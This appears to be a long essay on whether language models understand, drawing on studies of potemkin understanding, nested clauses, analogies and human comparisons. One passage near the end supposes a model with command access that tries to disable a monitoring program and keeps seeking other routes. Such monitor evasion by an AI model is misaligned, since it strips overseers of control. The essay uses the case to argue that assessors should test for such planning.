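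In the formal version of this idea, an *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that gives 1 to everything valid under that interpretation and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is f*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a human can answer all correctly only if their interpretation is f*.

Suppose people misunderstood haiku in only two ways, by thinking that the lines must have five, eight and five syllables or that any three-line poem counts. A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because people with either wrong idea would accept it and everyone else would reject it. But a machine might have a third wrong idea, such as that a haiku is any three-line poem with seventeen syllables. It would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem, which has eighteen, but wrongly accept a poem with lines of six, six and five. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing such a test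 without understanding the concept *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades.

To look for it, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, and then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

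| Task | Example | Average share wrong | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 28% | 24–33% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% | 29–52% |

(The published rate for classifying is 0.55. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the share of errors to make 1 stand for chance.)

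In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it said that the lines did not rhyme. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of rhyme would have said that they did. To see how common such conflicts were, the researchers had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same models in a separate query whether each one was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, did so under 2% of the time.

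The argument depends on the premise that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but Mancoridis and colleagues barely tested this. No human participants attempted the tasks. To show that the tasks were not too hard for people, they present examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but they chose those examples for that purpose. They also simulated a stricter keystone, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. This makes it less likely that the choice of keystone explains the result, but it does not show whether people who can define a concept can also use it.

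A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, points out that students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. Some of the tasks also look difficult for people who do understand. One is to write a three-by-three table of payoffs in which no number appears twice and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. An economics student could know what Pareto optimality is and still make a mistake. The post nevertheless doubts that people would go wrong as often as the models did. That seems right for haiku and rhyme schemes, but without human results we don't know how big the difference is.

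Even if the premise is true, potemkins don't refute a deflationary concept of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues equate understanding a concept with having the interpretation f*, which depends only on the answers one would give, and they found the failures by asking more questions. They criticise a standard of evidence, the short exam designed for humans. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who want 10,000 questions, would agree with that criticism.

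### Newer models and jagged performance

More recent studies have looked for similar gaps between knowing a rule and applying it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted. The researchers scored both tasks from 0 to 1, deducting for wrong inclusions and omissions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 higher at judging than at listing when it had to answer immediately, but the gap fell to less than 0.01 when it could reason first.

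Several smaller models that were bad at listing could write a short program expressing the same rule almost perfectly. They evidently had the rule but had trouble producing the whole list in one go. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, this was a performance failure that concealed a competence. An examiner who asked only for lists would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the rule. Some of the 2025 potemkins may have been failures of this kind.

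Reasoning does not always help, though. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* also includes a task with no short rule to apply, in which models write tests that should accept every correct solution to a programming problem. Reasoning narrowed the gap for Claude Opus but not for GPT-5.1. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models both accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The reasoning models probably overlooked what the definitions left out because they knew enough to fill it in. People would also find many of the errors in these definitions hard to spot.

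In people, being good at one thing often predicts being good at similar things, so we can infer a good deal from a few results. But LLMs can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same to us. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this unevenness in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, using an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

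*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that small changes in wording often trip people up too, so brittleness alone does not separate LLMs from us. Examples like the kiwis also go out of date quickly, but some unevenness remained in 2026. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on eligibility rules in March of that year. They made no mistakes on one set of 43 cases, but some did badly on rules whose exceptions had further exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly declared a 59-year-old veteran ineligible on all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. Several results had changed when the researchers repeated the tests six weeks later.

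A deflationist can treat jaggedness as one more fact about behaviour, which wider testing should reveal, but another of Mitchell's examples shows why such testing is harder than it sounds. Researchers trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and it was highly accurate. But it relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, which was more common with malignant lesions. To expose this, someone had to think of separating the rulers from the lesions, because thousands more photographs from the same source would have contained rulers in the same pattern.

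Leyton-Brown and Shoham's calculations have the same limitation, because 10,000 questions drawn at random justify conclusions only about questions drawn in the same way. People who examine students can choose better questions than a random draw would, because they know which mistakes students make. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new machine, and examining how it works may be the quickest way to find out what to ask it. Evidence about a machine's inner workings can therefore be useful even to someone who thinks that understanding is just giving good answers.

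### Crediting chatbots with minds

Most users never test a chatbot systematically, and many are open to the idea that it has a mind. In a survey published by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in 2024, about two-thirds of US participants attributed at least some capacity for conscious experience to ChatGPT. In its announcement of the result, *Is AI conscious?*, the University of Waterloo answered "Most people say yes".

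A follow-up shows that this is too strong. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults the same question in the summer of 2024, on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. Although 57% of the participants chose a number above 1, the median answer was 6. A person who answers 6 is probably declining to rule consciousness out rather than expressing a belief in it. The participants also rated ChatGPT much higher on mental capacities such as planning and reasoning (59 on average) than on those such as fear and happiness (12).

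The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, the source of the earlier figure of about a third of people in seventy countries, need similar care. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 36.3% of people had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". This combines two different experiences, so the figure would include someone who felt understood without suspecting consciousness. *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, from the same organisation, makes the bolder claim that one in three believed their AI had shown consciousness.

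Sincere attributions are also hard to distinguish from playful ones in surveys. As Shevlin notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, people sympathise with characters in novels without thinking that they exist, and some users of companion apps may be doing something similar. Other people are plainly sincere, such as Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, tried to find it a lawyer, and lost his job.

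*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites evidence that chatbots seem more conscious to people when their replies have an emotional tone, refer to a personal past or include remarks such as "I might be wrong". It also reports that people who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them, so experience with chatbots does not reliably prevent the ELIZA effect.

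### Misplaced trust

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people trust a chatbot more if they think it is conscious. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. When it contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time. They gained nothing by switching, because they and the advice were each right 62% of the time.

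Participants who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice considerably more often. Those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often, and there was strong evidence against any positive link between believing it conscious and taking its advice. These are correlations, so they don't prove that believing ChatGPT intelligent caused anyone to take its advice. But they suggest that when people rely on a chatbot for facts, the false beliefs to worry about are those about its abilities, which better behavioural tests could correct.

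The consequences can be serious. Chen and colleagues, in their review of machine understanding, note that people often discover a system's limits only after it has failed in real use, for example in healthcare or legal decisions. If an official relied on a model that misapplied an exception, as in the veteran's case, someone could lose a benefit they were entitled to. The official could not have foreseen the error from the model's good results on the 43 easier cases.

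Trusting a chatbot as a companion carries other risks. In the Global Dialogues, 67% of people said they used AI for emotional support at least once a month. After talking to an AI, 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs and only 4.8% felt less certain, which is worrying if some of those beliefs were false. Shevlin mentions cases of psychosis and suicide in which the user's belief that a chatbot had a mind often made things worse. People may also neglect their friends for a companion that they wrongly think cares about them.

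More testing is unlikely to help these users. They already know that the companion can produce sympathetic replies, and further conversation will only produce more of them. They may be wrong about whether anything behind the replies feels sympathy, and the replies will not settle that for someone who thinks sympathy requires feeling.

### Unresponsive patients

Standards based on behaviour can also be too demanding. Some people write good haiku but could not define one, so an examiner who asked only for definitions would wrongly fail them. In medicine, this kind of mistake can have serious consequences.

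After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this a vegetative state and diagnose it largely by behaviour, for instance by asking the patient to move a hand and watching for a consistent response. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006) tried commands that required no movement. They scanned the blood flow in the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive since a road accident five months earlier, while asking her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through her house. The tennis instruction produced activity in an area involved in planning movements, and the house instruction in areas involved in finding one's way around. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

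Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that it lasted for the full thirty seconds until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic reaction to a word should soon fade. Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) produced better evidence in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*. They told one patient to imagine tennis for "yes" and the house for "no", and then asked six simple questions about the patient's life. The scans matched the correct answer for five of them. The questions did not mention tennis or houses, so the patient had to remember the code, understand each question and know the answer. Nobody could communicate with this patient at the bedside.

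Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 patients from six centres to find out how common such cases are. They gave patients commands, such as to imagine opening and closing a hand, while recording their brain activity with scans, scalp electrodes, or both.

| Patients | Number | Brain activity followed the commands |
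|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The patients were not a random sample, so the 25% figure may not hold for unresponsive patients in general. All 112 patients in the second row could visibly follow commands, yet the brain tests missed 62% of them. A patient who fails both kinds of test may therefore still understand speech.

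### What dispositions and wider testing can repair

The student who passes an exam by rote is the opposite of Owen's patient. A student may have learnt by heart that a strictly dominant strategy is the best choice whatever the other players do, and still be unable to find one in a table of payoffs. Someone who saw only the exam result would wrongly conclude that the student understands. Under the deflationary concept, the student is correctly judged not to understand, because they are not disposed to answer new questions correctly. Teachers set unfamiliar examples to expose this problem. The same reply works for ELIZA and for potemkins, provided that someone thinks of the right questions.

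Asking Owen's patient more questions at the bedside would have achieved nothing. A deflationist can still say she had the right dispositions, because she would have answered if she had been able to move. Block's version of the behavioural definition already covered paralysed people. On this view, the patient understood English because of her abilities, and the doctors were wrong only about what those abilities were.

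This saves the concept, but applying it now requires information about the brain. Nobody knew that the patient had these dispositions until researchers scanned her. If "behaviour" includes any inner activity that an instrument can detect, then her brain activity counts as behaviour, like the blinks that some paralysed people use to communicate. But EQUATION's arithmetic then counts too, and Dr Benchmark has no reason left to ignore it.

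It is also unclear what "would have answered if" means. A second patient, whose injury had destroyed the ability to understand language, would also answer questions if surgeons could somehow repair enough of the brain. We want to say that this repair would create the ability afresh, while the first patient's repair would only let them express an ability they already had. We can't distinguish the two cases by behaviour, since neither patient responds now and both would respond after the repair. To distinguish them, we need to know which parts of the brain are responsible for understanding and which only control movement.

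A deflationist can accept all this and still hold that understanding is a matter of what a system can do. Evidence about its inner workings then matters because it reveals abilities hidden by a damaged body or a badly chosen task. Such evidence matters more to people persuaded by Block's look-up machine, which has all the right behavioural dispositions but, they think, no intelligence. Owen's team could interpret the patient's scan because healthy volunteers had followed the same instructions in the same scanner. Researchers who study LLMs have no such volunteers, so they have to find out what an inner state does in other ways, for example by altering it and seeing how the answers change.

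## What demanding standards get wrong

The doctors who examined Owen's patient at the bedside missed her understanding because they asked for a movement she could not make. Psychologists who study animals have long worried more about seeing understanding where there is none, and the rule they adopted to prevent this leads them to miss real understanding too.

### Morgan's canon

Nineteenth-century books on animal minds relied heavily on stories about clever pets. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony push his head between the railings in various places, happen to lift the latch one day, and find the right place more and more quickly over the following weeks. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

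In 1894 Morgan proposed what psychologists now call *Morgan's canon*, the rule that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Trial and error is enough to explain Tony's trick, so we should not credit him with understanding latches.

Morgan had good evidence for the simpler explanation, since he had seen the trials and the errors. But people also apply the canon without such evidence, and with a little imagination they can explain almost any behaviour by habit and luck. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the canon guards against false attributions by inviting a second error. A psychologist who always chooses the lower faculty may miss many capacities that animals have. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this second error *anthropodenial*, the rejection of humanlike explanations of animal behaviour whatever the evidence. Sober's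 advice, which Millière and Rathkopf quote, was that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

Defenders of the canon can reply that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, but it isn't obvious which explanation is simpler. Trial and error is a simpler process than reasoning, but if chimpanzees and humans behave alike, a shared motive needs to have evolved only once, in a common ancestor. De Waal therefore thought that a shared motive was the simplest explanation when related species act alike in similar circumstances. His argument is strong for chimpanzees, much weaker for octopuses, and doesn't apply to LLMs, which share no ancestor with us. LLMs resemble us because they learned from our writing, which is a reason to expect imitation as well as shared abilities.

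Scientists once denied that New Caledonian crows reason about causes, and took decades to widely accept it. These birds make hooked tools, have bent wire into hooks to reach food, and can use one tool to fetch another. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* recounts how sceptics attributed such feats first to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a specialised adaptation, and asked for a harder test each time. Their mistake was to keep raising the standard after the crows had met it, though some of their doubts were reasonable. Biologists later found that wild New Caledonian crows bend twigs when they make tools, so bending wire was less of an invention than it first appeared.

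A better response is to find a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. The demonstrator had moved one of the more distant balls. A bee that merely copied would have moved that ball too, but when the observers took their turn alone, they rolled the nearest one.

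### Two biases about machines

Millière and Rathkopf describe two similar ways of underrating LLMs. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that an LLM lacks a competence whenever it fails a task designed to measure it. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror might still not remove a mark from its body because the mark doesn't bother it. A model can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the competence being tested.

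Some of these reasons lie in the task. LLMs used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to its letters. They compare this to a limit on perception, although the mistake looked like an inability to count to three.

Another reason is a lack of computation. In one experiment, a model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. The researchers could vary how many rounds of internal processing the model did before answering. After a few rounds it gave "jars" the higher probability, but with more rounds "glow sticks" became more probable. Its weights and the question stayed the same. Most users see the same effect when a model answers better after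 writing out its reasoning.

One process can also interfere with another, as memorised answers did in the modular-addition networks.

*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the bias of assuming that when a model succeeds by a different method from humans, its solution cannot be general, however well it performs. The addition networks are a good counterexample, because their trigonometric method is nothing like a schoolchild's but works for new sums. Millière and Rathkopf think competence depends on how general and flexible a method is, not on whether it resembles ours.

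Millière and Rathkopf think we have to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not a list of necessary conditions. One could object that the human way of doing things is the only standard we have, because humans are our only undisputed example of thinking with language and LLMs learned from human text. But if we defined a competence as requiring neurons, machines would lack it by definition, and no experiment on a machine would be relevant.

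An unusual method can still be a bad one. The skin-cancer network's reliance on rulers is a defect because it doesn't generalise, so criticising it isn't chauvinism. Searle isn't a chauvinist in this sense either, because his objection concerns meaning. He would deny that a program understands arithmetic even if it used exactly our methods.

### Asking for a judgement or measuring probabilities

Three disputes about LLMs concerned whether a failure reflected missing competence. In one, about grammar, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three models in 2023 whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to say yes, and the researchers concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

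But speakers can know a language without being able to discuss its grammar. Most four-year-olds say "every child has" and could not explain what "grammatically correct" means. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing for this kind of knowledge. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as these:

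- Rachelle had bought that chair.
- Rachelle had bought that chairs.

In one test, Hu and Frank showed a model two sentences and asked which was more grammatical. In the other, they measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, without asking it anything. They tested thirteen models with one billion to seventy billion weights. The models generally did better when the researchers compared probabilities. When asked for a judgement, models from two of the five families did hardly better than guessing. The gap between the tests tended to be smaller for larger models, and the same was true for tests of analogies and word prediction. Auxiliary oversight is therefore likely to make us underestimate small models the most, just as difficult instructions mislead us more about young children than about adults.

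Hu and Frank used only one wording of the question, but Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had tried three wordings, in English and Chinese, with similar results.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of Dentella's sentences with one that differed only in the relevant feature, then compared the probabilities the models gave to each. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except clauses nested inside other clauses, where people had also done badly, with 47% correct. Hu and colleagues also noticed that Dentella's models had answered in their own words, while the human participants had pressed one of two keys. When they gave four models the participants' exact instructions, two older models still performed near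 chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the humans. So by 2024, the strongest models were no longer held back by being asked for an explicit judgement.

But comparing probabilities can be too lenient. A model might prefer "every child has" to "every child have" merely because "child has" is a common pair of words. Testing for more than familiarity with word pairs requires sentences in which the neighbouring words suggest the wrong answer.

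### Nested clauses

A good example is "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red." The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although the plural "cabinets" is closer and "keys" is also plural. Many linguists care about such sentences because they regard the ability to nest one clause inside another as a hallmark of human language.

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural verbs. Without "near the cabinets", the models almost always favoured the correct form of the inner verb. When those words were included and a singular noun came between two plural ones, as in the example, they favoured the wrong form more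 than half the time. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models had a shortcoming in recursive processing. In an earlier Italian experiment, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), people also found the inner verb difficult but did better than chance.

Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the human participants received instructions, examples and feedback before the test, while the models received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen, then at DeepMind, repeated the test on a newer model, Chinchilla, and put a few example sentences before each question. Chinchilla did better than the humans even in the hardest conditions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) adds that two examples were enough for a smaller model to match people, and that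 eight improved its results further. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that, even after training, people performed near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

The examples may have taught Chinchilla something it had not known, but the training may equally have taught the humans something. If we accept the participants' trained performance as evidence of a competence they already had, we need a reason to treat the model differently. However, Chinchilla's success does not prove that GPT-2 had the competence all along, because Chinchilla was a different and much larger model.

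Later results are much better for the models, but comparisons with people can still be unfair. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) used sentences with two nested clauses, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", and then asked, for example, whom the student liked. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, answered 98% of these questions correctly, and people answered 32%. But the participants saw one word at a time, for less than half a second each, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer, while the models were given the whole sentence at once. Concluding that people can't understand nested clauses would be the same mistake that critics of Lakretz and colleagues found in the comparison with GPT-2.

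Some doubts about the models remain. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with up to six nested clauses, half of them absurd, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." A system that relies on sentence structure should do equally well on sensible and absurd sentences. Three models from 2025 that answered without first reasoning got about 80% right with one nested clause, but only 24–52% with six. With three or more nested clauses, they did better on the sensible sentences, so they apparently relied partly on what usually happens in the world. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but did not entirely remove the problem. However, people hardly ever nest six clauses, so most of the decline in accuracy has little to do with ordinary language.

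### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The third dispute concerned analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on these and several other kinds of analogy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar sequences, so they changed the order of the alphabet. Suppose the new alphabet begins *m, q, a, t, z*. If *mqa* changes to *mqt*, *qat* should change to *qaz*. The rule is the same, but remembering the usual alphabet no longer helps.

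Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside people (136 of them, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, 2026). The people did about as well with the scrambled alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to reason by analogy was less general than people's.

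Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also required counting places along an unfamiliar list, which the models of the time did badly. A person can do this by glancing back at the alphabet on the page. When the researchers let a model write and run short programs to do the counting, its accuracy improved. This was the right kind of reply because it tested their explanation. If the model had been unable to see the analogy, help with counting should have made little difference. A program that counts letters doesn't work out which rule to apply, so something still had to do that, even if, as a sceptic may say, the credit belongs to the model and its programs together.

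Other evidence from the period fits both explanations. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one open model, Llama-3.1 70B, became less accurate as the alphabet moved further from its normal order. Moving more letters makes the memorised alphabet less useful, but it also means that more problems require counting.

The best models can now handle scrambled alphabets. In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave five models six types of problem, including some in which the letters were two places apart (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*).

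| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the two-place problems, so four of the five models beat them. The amount of computation again made a difference, as GPT-5.4 scored 89% on the one-place problems with its reasoning effort set to low, instead of 99%. Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, and GLM-5.3's results show that a recent model can still do badly. But the general claim that LLMs cannot solve analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet fits the models of 2024 and is no longer true.

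### When fragile success is evidence against a capacity

Lewis and Mitchell were using what Grzankowski and colleagues call the *robustness strategy*. It has three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on a task of one of those types.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

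Teachers reason in this way when they suspect a student of rote learning. The conclusion is only that our confidence should fall. How far it should fall depends on how likely a competent model would be to fail the same task. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a model has some capacity, and a model without it would fail a new task 80% of the time. If a model with the capacity would fail only 5% of the time, one failure should reduce our confidence to

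0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 6%.

Now suppose the task also requires counting, so that even a model with the capacity would fail 60% of the time. The same failure should then reduce our confidence only to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.80) ≈ 43%.

The robustness strategy is therefore sound when the new task demands little beyond the capacity itself, or when researchers have removed the extra demands and the model still fails. It is stronger still when a rival explanation predicts the pattern of failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, so the difference suggests that GPT-4 was partly guessing the likely message. People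 do this too when they overlook a misprint in a predictable sentence, but van Duijn and colleagues think the gap is too large for a system with a robust grasp of the task. Models that reason before answering do much better, although likely messages remain easier for them.

Another of their examples is less damaging than it looks. Some models could name a celebrity's parent but, given the parent's name, could not name the celebrity. The failure was in retrieving what they had learned in training. The models could infer that if A is B's parent, B is A's child, because they reversed the facts without difficulty when researchers put them in the prompt.

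Anyone who uses the strategy also has to decide how new a task must be. If a problem differs from one in the training data only in its characters' names, success on it is weak evidence of a general ability. But people also do better on problems that resemble ones they have practised, and a sceptic who discounts every success with a precedent will discount nearly all successes.

### Denials that name no evidence

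Lewis and Mitchell's doubts were testable, so later results could bear on them, but other denials can't be tested. Gilestro discusses an argument by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls AI "agency without intelligence". As Gilestro reconstructs it, intelligence requires processing meanings, and LLMs process only the formal structure of text, so they are not intelligent. Gilestro objects that nothing an LLM did could count against this. Both a correct answer and an explanation of it would be more processing of form.

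That doesn't necessarily make the argument bad. Nobody could find a married bachelor either, and philosophers can defend a constitutive standard by argument rather than experiment. But the claim that LLMs process only form is about particular machines, so it needs evidence, as well as an account of meaning that specifies what would count as evidence. Millikan's account does this by making the question depend on whether training selected a model's inner states for tracking facts. Without such an account, researchers could study LLMs for decades and still not confirm or correct the claim.

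Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that LLMs keep improving and to say at what point they would change their minds. Their answer should describe a test that someone could run, apply equally to people and animals, and be fixed in advance, as the standards for crows were not. People who attribute understanding to LLMs should likewise say which failures would persuade them that a model does not understand.

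The demand for a test is too strict for some sceptics, however. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience cannot describe an agreed test for experience, because none exists. But this also means that no machine has failed one. Unless they have another argument that machines lack experience, they are justified in saying only that they don't know whether a machine understands.

### Planning that is "not real"

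A denial can also lead to bad predictions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, its internal activity already represented possible rhyming words. When researchers suppressed the activity for one of these words, or inserted a different word, the model wrote a different second line. Someone who was sure that a next-token predictor could look only one word ahead would not have predicted this.

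Planning a rhyme is harmless, but the same mistake could matter a great deal to someone assessing whether a model is safe to release. Suppose an assessor is testing an LLM that can run commands on a company's computers. The model writes that a monitoring program is slowing it down and that it will switch the program off. The assessor believes that planning requires conscious intention, so they decide this isn't real planning and ignore it. The command fails because the model lacks permission. If the text reflected an inner state that guides the model's actions, the model may well look for another way to switch off the monitor, much as Dennett's dinner guest takes the next bus when she misses the first. Having dismissed the text, the assessor has no reason to expect another attempt.

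Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "only predicting tokens" describes whatever an LLM produces, so the description doesn't help predict what the model will do. Attributing a goal to the model does help, and the assessor can test the prediction by blocking the model's first route in a sealed test environment and watching what it does next. If the model makes no further attempt, its written plan was a poor guide to its behaviour. If it keeps finding new routes, the assessor still has to protect the monitor, even if they reserve the word "planning" for conscious beings.

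## Standards of performance that humans fail

A sceptic may discount an LLM's good answers because it also gives silly ones. One way to examine this standard is to check whether people meet it.

### The parity argument

The *parity argument* applies to any capacity C and any standard S:

1. Suppose that meeting S is necessary for having C.
2. Some humans do not meet S.
3. Those humans have C.
4. So meeting S is not necessary for having C, and the supposition is false.

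Owen's unresponsive patient is an example. If C is understanding spoken English and S is carrying out spoken commands, she failed S and had C. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep S has three options:

- *Deny that people fail S under fair conditions.* The patient would have carried out the commands if she had been able to move, so testing her by movement was unfair.
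- *Deny that those people have C.* Most adults would fail an exam in calculus, and the natural conclusion is that they don't understand calculus, not that the exam demands too much.
- *Keep S as evidence only.* Doctors are right to begin by asking patients to move a hand, because most people who understand the request and are awake will do it.

If people fail a standard S and still reason, then an LLM's failure to meet S is not enough to show that it cannot reason, and a sceptic needs other grounds. But the argument doesn't show that the LLM can reason. Penguins are birds that cannot fly, so flight isn't necessary for being a bird, but this doesn't make a stone a bird. Likewise, making the same mistakes as people doesn't make an LLM a reasoner.

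The argument that a standard is too strict because humans fail it depends on how many of them fail. If nobody meets the standard, then denying the capacity to those who fail means denying it to everyone, which few people will accept for reasoning or understanding. If only some people fail, the sceptic can say that those people lack the capacity, just as some people can't do calculus. The argument then needs separate evidence that they have it, such as the brain scans of Owen's patient.

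Standards that look lenient can exclude nearly everyone. Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's standard, a system that understands a subject may give about one ridiculous answer in 2,000. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* cites experiments in which people who could correctly state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number, and many who got it right still thought it "less even" than 400. Someone who made such a slip once in 200 numbers would exceed the limit tenfold, though they obviously know what an even number is. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could reply that the slip came from hurry or tiredness and shouldn't count. That is reasonable, but they would then have to make similar allowances for machines.

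### Anthropofabulation

People are often surprised to learn that they fail a standard, because they think they reason better than they do. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the resulting mistake *anthropofabulation*, which he defines as tying the criteria for a capacity to an exaggerated idea of typical human performance. This combines the error of using human performance as the standard with the error of overestimating it.

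Buckner's main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees have had some success at taking account of what a rival can see, but they have largely failed at similar tasks that require cooperation. Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics conclude that chimpanzees lack a theory of mind, which they think requires representing mental states explicitly and reasoning about them across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings with one another.

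Buckner marks a capacity with one plus sign if it requires typical human performance and with two if it requires the best that humans can do. The first standard may be defensible for a term that comes from human psychology, but the second excludes most of what people do, including most of the behaviour that psychologists introduced the term to explain.

As a corrective, Buckner recommends David Hume's rule that if people and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it the same way in both. Hume complained that philosophers' explanations assumed a subtlety of thought that animals, children and even ordinary adults lack. Buckner takes the rule to require equal scepticism, so a psychologist who doubts whether a chimpanzee is thinking about what its rival sees should ask the same about the people in the comparison.

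Buckner suggests deciding how strict a definition should be by weighing its scope (how many cases it covers) against its power (how much we learn from it about those cases). Povinelli's definition of theory of mind may have considerable power, because the rare ability it picks out could help to explain language and politics. But it has little scope even among people, since it covers working out why a colleague lied but almost nothing of what happens when someone sees at once that a friend is cross. Buckner also allows that anthropofabulation can lead to a true verdict. Chimpanzees may lack a theory of mind on every sensible definition, but a definition that most human behaviour fails is a bad reason to think so.

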